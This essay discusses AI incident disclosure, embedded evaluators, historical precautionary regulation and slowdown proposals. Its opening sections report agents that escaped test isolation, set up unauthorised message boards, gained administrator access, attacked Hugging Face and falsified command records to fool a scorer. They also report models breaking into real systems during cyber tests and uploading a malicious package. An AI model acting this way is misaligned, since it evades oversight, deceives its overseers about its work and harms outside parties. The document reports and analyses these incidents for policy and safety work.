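Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July, but there had been earlier signs. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that on 26 June a model had gained administrator access to the software system that the agents later used for their messages. Either OpenAI missed these signs or it did too little about them. Observers also knew that this kind of incident might happen, though they couldn't say when or to whom. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in February and March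 that assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of cases in which agents misbehaved.

### What the investigators could see

On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents, and the next day it agreed with OpenAI to investigate this one. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, but they warn that the agents were often unreliable.

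The investigators found that agents had learned to falsify the records that observers depend on. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. Every falsification METR found was a small test, but METR couldn't rule out larger ones that were harder to detect. The agents wrote that they wanted to trick the automated scorer, and METR found no case where they said they wanted to deceive people. The agents also made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, so the investigators could follow what they were doing. If future models learned to hide their reasoning too, an investigation like this would reveal much less.

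OpenAI decided much of what the investigators could examine. It chose the dates and agreed with METR on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. Those are probably the questions a regulator would most want answered. The investigators also couldn't experiment on the main model involved. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

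OpenAI was more open than it had to be. The visit was originally planned for two days, but after METR used its drafts to point out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided much fuller records. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) described what both organizations had found and what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

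OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident, and other companies treated it as a warning. Amodei argued that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. But similar cases kept appearing, with a new one exposed every week or two from late August, according to a report from Ukraine, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Agents may have been misbehaving more often, or people may have been looking harder.

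### Anthropic's four incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. It assessed them together in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

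These incidents resemble OpenAI's in that all five began as hacking tests and involved a model attacking someone unconnected to the test. But OpenAI's agents found their own way out of isolation, worked together and tampered with records, whereas Anthropic's models used access that people had mistakenly left open, and the company found no attempt at concealment. Human error is easier to correct than a model's tendency to cheat. Anthropic still judged its models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

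Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, and Meta reported an incident about a week later. One company's admission may make it easier for others to search their records and admit similar problems. It is unclear how many of these incidents Anthropic and Meta would have disclosed if OpenAI had said nothing. British government testers reported a separate case involving a Claude model, which is a reason not to depend on a developer's own list of incidents.

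### What disclosure can miss

Amodei concedes that developers choose what to report. SB 53 limits that choice, but less than it may seem. It counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and the agents wrote that they were trying to fool a scorer, so OpenAI's lawyers could probably have made a respectable argument that California wasn't entitled to a report.

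Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to observe. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. SB 53 requires a public transparency report only when a developer releases a model, so the prototype would never have had one. Incident reports must say whether internal use was involved, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The state would learn something from these reports and from the confidential summaries of internal risks, but the public and the companies that such a model might attack would see neither.

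Pre-release tests have their own problems, including the evaluation gap that Bengio and colleagues describe. Government testers can reduce this gap by looking at what a model can do at its worst. NIST, the American standards agency, says that its AI centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. But Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Testers who see only final scores may also misjudge a model's abilities. The ExploitGym agents, for example, spent days trying to make failures look like successes.

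Government testing may also be hidden from the public. In August the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised a White House framework for evaluating frontier models because officials would not say which companies it covered, what criteria it used or who the evaluators were. This secrecy matters a great deal if testing is meant to let the public judge whether officials should have acted, but less if it is meant to let officials act, since they will have the results.

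Researchers would depend less on a model's outward behaviour if they could read its internal activity. Anthropic already runs monitors based partly on tools that translate this activity into text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that such translation was proving workable, but that fully explaining how a model works had been difficult. The interpretability team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. They might catch a deceptive model, but a company would take a considerable risk by relying on them to show that a model was honest.

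### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to address several of these problems, since they can look at records the company didn't choose to publish. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

Anthropic began giving outside evaluators employee-like access in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

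The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that METR will publish its findings and that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. The article added that OpenAI had not yet announced a similar plan, although Altman had welcomed the idea.

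METR had already shown that deeper access can help outside reviewers challenge a company's risk assessment. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it.

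METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside observer should find this sort of problem, which a company assessing its own work might be slow to admit.

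The public can't check how METR reached its view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who fears a race, but it means readers have to trust METR on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Even METR remained very uncertain, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

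Giving evaluators access may not be enough. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Access also creates a security risk, since anyone who breaks into evaluators' systems might learn a company's secrets. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had probed its infrastructure earlier in the year, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

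Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is useful, but a bank examiner works for a government that can order the bank to change, whereas METR's staff are guests whom Anthropic could ask to leave. Even official examiners can see much of the danger and still not use their powers in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors who had identified weaknesses had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

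### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
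2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. That seems generous, because the accord asks for an outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't ask the company to embed one. An auditor that visited once a year and read the documents it was given could arguably meet the third condition. The fourth layer may be more valuable, since it helps bad news reach people who can stop a project.

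The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an assessment firm complained of a giant loophole in the deal and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services, so she would gain from stricter rules, but someone does need to decide who qualifies as an auditor.

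### What would count as success

A warning succeeds if, before the harm happens, it reaches someone with the power to act and changes what that person does. OpenAI's discovery that Astra could break into well-defended systems meets this test fairly well, because the company added safeguards before releasing the model. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't meet it, though the disclosures that followed may have prevented later attacks.

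Delays are easier to measure than success, and those of 2026 varied a good deal.

| What happened | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents began using unauthorised message boards in training in May | OpenAI's conference talk in August | About three months |
| The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July | OpenAI's announcement on 21 July | 8 days |
| The same attack | METR's and OpenAI's detailed reports on 26 August | 44 days |
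| Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July | METR's review on 5 November | 113 days |

The last delay is longer than Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. If evaluators took 113 days to report on a new model, the company could start using that model to build the next one before anyone outside had read the report. METR now works inside Anthropic, so its next reviews may be quicker. Anthropic can also act on what the evaluators tell it long before they publish, but a government that depends on published reports can't.

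A long period without alarming reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that AI systems were behaving well or that observers were missing problems. One way to find out would be to test the observers. A company could secretly train a model to cheat in a particular way, or plant falsified commands in a set of transcripts, and see whether its evaluators noticed and how long they took. If they usually missed the problem, a clean report on a real model would be weak evidence that the model was behaving well.

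Disclosure seems to change how companies behave. METR's criticism that OpenAI's data was incomplete led OpenAI to provide more, and other companies disclosed incidents of their own after seeing OpenAI embarrassed. TechCrunch reported in October that Anthropic was cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet. The fines in SB 53 probably have little to do with this. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and the maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million. Investors probably have more influence. IT之家 reports that Anthropic spent much of its presentation to them describing its safety measures.

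The same pressure can discourage disclosure if a company that reports honestly suffers more than one that keeps quiet. For this reason, METR worried about deterring other companies from inviting investigators. A law can reduce the problem by requiring every developer to report the same kinds of incident, including those that injure nobody. Regulators would then hear about the next improvised message board even if it never led to an attack, provided somebody at the company had noticed it.

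## How early and late action turned out with other technologies

Governments have often had to decide whether to restrict a technology before they knew how dangerous it was. Their record gives some evidence about whether they more often act needlessly or too late, and which mistake does more harm. But the record is lopsided, because historians can count the deaths a dangerous product caused, while hardly anyone counts the deaths that occurred because a useful product arrived late.

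### Counting false alarms

The best-known collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second volume of a study that began in 2001. Most of the cases are warnings that governments ignored. The editors chose them with advice from the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of health scientists whose founders included Irving Selikoff, a doctor who helped prove that asbestos causes cancer. They also looked for authors with long experience of each subject, which made the chapters well informed. The collection can show how governments come to ignore good warnings, but it can't be used to estimate what share of warnings are good, because the cases are not a fair sample.

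The agency knew that false alarms were missing. While preparing the 2001 volume, the editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. They accepted a case only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected danger didn't exist.

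| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists still don't know | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

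Hansen and Tickner's figures don't fully support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. They judged the danger real or false without qualification in only 32 of the 88 cases, and four of those 32, or one in eight, were false alarms. Another 32 cases remain unresolved.

Critics also dispute the verdicts. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study counts some highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, complains in *The perils of precaution* that the study counts a scare as a false alarm only if a government acts on it. The group wrongly says that the study left the MMR scare undecided, but its complaint about the definition is fair, since that scare led fewer British parents to vaccinate their children.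 The definition also excludes rules that reduce one risk and increase another, which is what many opponents of slowing AI expect a slowdown to do.

Only two of the four accepted false alarms led to restrictions on a technology. American regulators put warning labels on saccharin and were slow to let companies irradiate food to kill germs. In the other two, the government encouraged farmers to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned, and vaccinated people against an epidemic that never came.

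That vaccination campaign began in 1976, after swine flu infected soldiers at an American army base. One government adviser had suggested stockpiling a vaccine and using a clearer sign of an epidemic as the trigger for distributing it, but other officials thought distribution would then take too long. About 40 million people received the vaccine before reports of a rare nerve disease stopped the campaign. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision to vaccinate was defensible, because the virus resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Stockpiling would have been the better plan only if officials could have vaccinated people quickly enough after the trigger.

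Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can quickly notice and correct overregulation. That was true of swine flu, but the Food and Drug Administration approved no new uses of food irradiation from the late 1960s until the 1980s. Some harms of caution are also very hard to see. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2014) suggests that the United States may have been too strict in refusing blood from people who might have caught mad cow disease in Europe, a rule that restricted 6 to 8% of the country's blood supply. If a patient was harmed because a hospital ran short of blood, nobody would have recorded the rule as the cause.

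### Leaded petrol and asbestos

In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead in petrol would be a "serious menace to the public health". Effective action did not begin until 1973, when the Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction in the lead content of petrol. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes the years in between. Herbert Needleman took part in the dispute himself, and his research helped to show that lead harms children.

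By 1925 about a dozen workers who made the lead additive for gasoline had died, and newspapers had shown others leaving the factory in straitjackets. That May the government held a conference, and the manufacturer suspended sales until a committee of scientists had studied the danger to the public. The committee examined 252 people over seven months and found "no good grounds" for a ban. It warned that lead might poison people over longer periods and insisted that the research continue. The Public Health Service never did that research, and for the next 40 years the industry conducted and paid for all the studies of the additive.

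The pause of 1925 failed even though it had one manufacturer, a clear end and a scientific purpose. Seven months was too short to detect slow poisoning, and a provisional answer became permanent because nobody had to check it again. A short pause in AI development to find out whether AI is safe could fail for the same reasons.

Lead disappeared from American petrol partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet new pollution rules. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in petrol halved, and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37%. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol, in July 2021. *Era of leaded petrol over* (United Nations Environment Programme, 2021) estimates that the worldwide ban prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year. The UN programme led the campaign for the ban, so its estimate may be too high, but even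 a tenth of that figure would mean 120,000 early deaths for each year of delay.

Action on asbestos took even longer. In 1898, Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1930, a government inquiry found that 66% of people who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years had asbestosis, a serious lung disease. Britain introduced dust controls the next year, but Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, count only two prosecutions before 1969. Britain banned all forms of asbestos in 1998. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced a ban on the country's remaining uses in March 2024, according to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.*

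Part of the difficulty was that asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. By the time doctors had studied one group of workers, factories had become less dusty, and manufacturers could say that the findings were out of date. AI companies can say the same about reviews of models that are only months old, such as METR's November review of Anthropic's July models.

By 1918 some American and Canadian insurers had recognized the danger of asbestos and refused to cover asbestos workers. Dean Ball hopes that insurers will push AI companies into accepting independent safety checks, but asbestos manufacturers carried on despite the refusals, and insurers forgot what they had known. Asbestos claims later contributed to the near-collapse of Lloyd's of London.

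The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. According to a Dutch estimate quoted by Gee and Greenberg, a ban in 1965 would have prevented about 34,000 of the country's 52,600 expected victims. Most experts accepted by 1965 that asbestos causes mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, so a ban then would not have required foresight. Both histories are therefore better evidence for independent research, and for acting on what it finds, than for restricting a technology before anyone has evidence against it. They are consistent with the view that AI should be observed first.

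### Nuclear power and new medicines

Those who think excessive caution does great harm often cite nuclear power, as Winter and Bullock do. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. If that is roughly right, building many more plants could have saved many more lives. But the estimate doesn't show how many more plants would have been built under lighter rules.

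American utilities had begun to abandon nuclear projects before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for the industry's decline. Hansen and Tickner report that by late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and cancelled nine. Inflation had made borrowing for construction expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Caution also played a part, because safety rules made plants more expensive to build. These causes are very difficult to separate, but regulation alone does not explain why so many plants were never built.

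Germany is a clearer test because its government closed working reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha compared what happened with an estimate of how power stations would have run without the closures. They found that coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In 2019 they put the cost at about $12 billion a year, including 1,100 extra deaths from air pollution. Their final version, published in 2022, put it at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. This is still good evidence that a precaution can cause deaths, although supporters of the closures can reply that the figures leave out any help the policy gave to wind and solar power.

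The FDA's caution about new drugs has both prevented and caused deaths. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, most of them outside the United States. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs and done more harm than good. His critics answered that the number was falling in other countries too, and that some of the missing drugs might have been useless.

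From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs that were later withdrawn. On these figures, the earlier delays had done more harm than good. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that year that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Hiring more reviewers may therefore be a better way to reduce delay than setting a strict deadline. A government that wants to license AI models faces a similar choice, because a badly staffed regulator could cause long delays without making anybody safer.

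### Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists headed by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses, or new resistance to antibiotics, might escape and infect people. Compliance was voluntary, and nobody inspected laboratories. Berg later said everyone had complied. That is plausible, because few laboratories could do the work, and their scientists knew one another, published in the same journals and often depended on the same public funders.

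In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, but that some experiments should stay off limits. One new precaution was to use bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory, and Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, spent much of the following year creating such a strain. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into detailed rules for the scientists it paid.

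The pause gave scientists time to develop safeguards, but it taught them less about how dangerous the experiments were. Much of the evidence on that came later and was reassuring, and the NIH began to relax its rules substantially within a few years. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the fears had been groundless. No recombinant DNA experiment is known to have caused an epidemic, though the precautions may be part of the reason. If Watson was right, this was a false alarm that led to regulation, but it isn't among Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases. It probably did little harm, because the strictest restrictions lasted only seven months and scientists could relax the later rules as they learned.

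It became harder to rely on scientists to follow the rules once a discovery could make money. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they had destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material.

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, so that scientists can learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at American government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments of this kind that were expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects at first, and the NIH later exempted roughly half of them.

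The government could enforce the pause through its grants, but had no such power over privately funded or foreign scientists. It also had to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 NIH officials questioned a project in which EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, was funding work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. They let it continue on condition that the scientists stop and report if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report a relevant result promptly, which EcoHealth denied. The condition was like the triggers people now propose for AI, and it relied on the restricted scientists to report that they had reached it.

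During the pause the government commissioned a long study of risks and benefits. Its biosecurity advisers concluded in 2016 that only a small share of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight. The pause ended in December 2017, more than three years after it began, when the health department introduced a special review for proposals to create potential pandemic viruses. Critics complained that the reviewers worked in secret. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function experiments.

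The two research pauses suggest that having few participants helps, but mainly if they depend on somebody who can notice and punish a breach. A clear condition for resuming also helps. The biologists at Asilomar could say which precautions each kind of experiment needed, whereas in 2014 the government promised only to write a policy and set no firm deadline. A pause must also last long enough to serve its purpose. Curtiss could make a safer bacterium in a year or two, but nobody could have measured the effects of leaded petrol on a generation of children in seven months.

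### Where AI is similar and where it differs

AI in 2026 resembles recombinant DNA in 1974 in that few organisations can build frontier models. But AI companies fund their own research, keep many of their methods secret and compete for customers, so they have more in common with the scientists racing for the insulin gene. A government stopped the virus researchers by withholding grants, but it couldn't stop AI companies that way. It would need a law or an agreement that covered all of them.

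AI developers also lack an equivalent of Curtiss's bacterium, which would die if it escaped. OpenAI's agents kept working after they left their test environment, and anyone who steals a model's weights can run them on another computer. A pause in AI development would be easier to justify if researchers could name such a safeguard and estimate how long it would take to build, but "learning how to align superintelligence" is a much less definite task.

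Some harms from AI become visible much faster than those from lead or asbestos, so observation is more useful than it was for asbestos. The attack on Hugging Face was public within two weeks. Other harms, such as any damage to students' learning, could take years to measure, and companies would have replaced the models by then.

A mistaken restriction also does less harm when a substitute is available. Hansen and Tickner point out that the delay to food irradiation did little harm to consumers because better hygiene could achieve much the same result. If AI training were halted, people would still have today's models, which can already do a great deal. But a patient who needs a medicine that only a more capable model could discover would have no substitute.

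None of these cases can show how large the largest loss in a regret table should be, since governments could still ban lead and asbestos after decades of deaths. The comparisons are probably most useful as evidence of how governments and companies respond to warnings.

The recombinant DNA pause also did not address the danger of secret rivals. The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to develop such weapons using the new genetics. A government that secretly trained a frontier model during an AI pause would need many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, which other countries would be more likely to notice than a few flasks of bacteria.

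## How much time slowing measures would buy

The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 used the time to design safeguards. Amodei writes that the question about the AI pause proposed in 2023 was always "what would you do with the extra time?" His answer in 2026 was to study the latest models, which were capable enough to misbehave. He called them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" for anyone trying to build AI safely. He also wanted the public to have more time to debate how society should use AI.

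Studying today's models helps only if it leads to safer ones later. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, the monthly risk of catastrophe is

(risk from running current models + risk from making them more capable) × e<sup>−S</sup>

where S measures what researchers know about safety. Slower development spreads the second kind of risk over more months without reducing its total, and it adds months of the first kind. If researchers learned nothing in the meantime, a slowdown would make a catastrophe more likely. In Gan's main scenario they learn a great deal, and one year of safety research at the usual level cuts the risk from every later model to about 36% of what it would have been. If the research were half as productive, the figure would be about 60%.

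These numbers can't show that Amodei is right, because Gan fitted them to the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

Companies could also do more safety research without slowing down. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers taking the computing power for this from customers. If customers gave up 11.5% of their services while AI was advancing rapidly, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. But computing power can't fully replace time. Gan assumes that some safety research needs no extra computing power, and that quadrupling the amount devoted to safety makes researchers learn only one and a half times as fast. A fair estimate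 of the benefits of a slowdown should therefore exclude those that companies could have achieved by devoting more computing power to safety.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the AI Futures Project thinks making AI safe will take much longer. Most of the measures that companies have tried or proposed would gain less time than either of these.

### What companies have already done

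OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down twice in the second half of 2026.

| Slowdown | Reason | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Mainly the attack on Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning | About two weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited access to the internet | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November to January | To protect the model's weights and improve its alignment | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |
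| Anthropic, after training each new frontier model | A first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Use of that model in research on more capable ones | 14 days |

OpenAI described its second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These changes were well-defined tasks, which helps explain how OpenAI could resume after 11 days.

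No incident prompted Anthropic's six-week training delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei described the delay as a precaution and said the company would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But according to Lifland, the AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

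Amodei and Lifland could both be right. A company may give up much of its lead by starting a training run late, but Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay and can use what they learned once the run begins. The delay may still help if it makes the model harder to steal.

Even a complete halt to capability research can delay progress by less time than the halt lasts. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to get from automating software engineering to beating human experts at virtually every mental task. Computing power doubles every six months, which by itself doubles the speed of research every year. If a company halted capability research for the first 12 months and then resumed at full speed, these assumptions imply that it would finish only about five months late. If it instead halted for 12 months after a year of research, it would finish about nine months late, because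 less work would remain to benefit from the added computing power.

A late halt therefore delays the most capable AI by more, but it does nothing about dangers that arise before the halt. Both figures assume that companies keep adding chips during the halt. If they stopped buying chips because they couldn't use them for research, the delay would be longer.

### How a waiting period works

Under Amodei's proposal, a company could finish training a model and release it, but would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build a more capable one. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a stricter version in detail:

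1. The company sends an auditor a short code computed from the model's exact weights, which starts the clock and shows if anyone has changed the model since.
2. Until the wait is over, staff may use that version of the model only for safety testing. The wait might begin at 10 days and rise to 90, since some problems take longer to appear in more capable models.
3. The company may continue training. If the rule stopped training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.
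4. The rule covers a whole family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.
5. In an emergency, the auditor may let the company use one particular version early, for instance to stop another model that is already doing damage.

The fourth rule makes it harder to avoid the wait by improving a model in many small steps.

Research doesn't stop during a wait, because staff can use the previous model. The delay therefore depends on how much better the new one is at research. Suppose the new model would make research k times as fast as its predecessor does. A wait of w days then delays the next model by

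w × (1 − 1/k) days

provided that researchers couldn't finish the next model with the old one before the wait ended. With a 60-day wait, the delay is 12 days if the new model makes research 25% faster, 30 days if it doubles the speed, and 54 days if it makes research ten times as fast. A waiting period thus does little while AI adds little to research, and more as recursive self-improvement takes hold.

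The delays also add up, so repeated 60-day waits can delay a later model by more than 60 days even though research never stops. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the fourth would arrive 90 days late after three waits.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive under such a rule. Lifland gives the Project's own estimates for two earlier milestones.

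| Wait | Delay to AI that can fully automate AI research | Delay to expert-beating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for waits of 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months for waits of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are the medians of wide ranges. For the longer waits, he assumes the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A rule that began later or covered only major releases would probably gain less time.

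Häggström estimated that a 14-day wait would cause a delay of 84 days, because he assumed that six generations of models would each be delayed by the full two weeks. Gould and Bostock estimated 37 days, because they expected researchers to continue with a model that was only slightly behind.

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. That seems right for a 60-day wait alone. But Amodei would let a regulator lengthen the wait substantially, and in August Lifland and colleagues suggested nine months. The first law doesn't have to provide two years if the regulator can extend the wait when models begin to speed up research much more.

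### Releasing the model during the wait

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants companies to wait at least 90 days after releasing a model to the public before using it to help build its successor. Developers could then learn from how people use the model. The public would also find out what AI can do, which matters because Patel expects companies to increasingly keep their best models to themselves.

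Patel argues that a company that can't trust a model with the public certainly shouldn't let it build a more powerful one. He is responding to people who say that some models are too dangerous to release, and he compares keeping such a model in-house to leaving a dangerous dog at home with a baby because it might bite someone in the park.

The reply works well for a model that might deceive its users or escape, but less well for one that obeys its users. For example, a company might safely let 100 trusted employees use a model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. Patel accepts that companies should build safeguards before releasing a model, and thinks they need most of the same safeguards for internal use. His rule could buy much more than 90 days if those safeguards took months to build, but it would also reward a company for releasing a model before the safeguards were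 ready.

### Capping the computing power for research

Limiting the computing power available for research would have a more immediate effect. Lifland and colleagues first suggested in August that companies should devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers and at least 25% to safety research, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. Because rivals could use what was published, a company would be reluctant to label work that made models more capable as safety research, so an auditor wouldn't have to decide which projects were really about safety.

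By November the group had a simpler proposal. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how a company would disclose what it uses its chips for:

1. It records every job that runs on its chips, including who started the job and how long it took.
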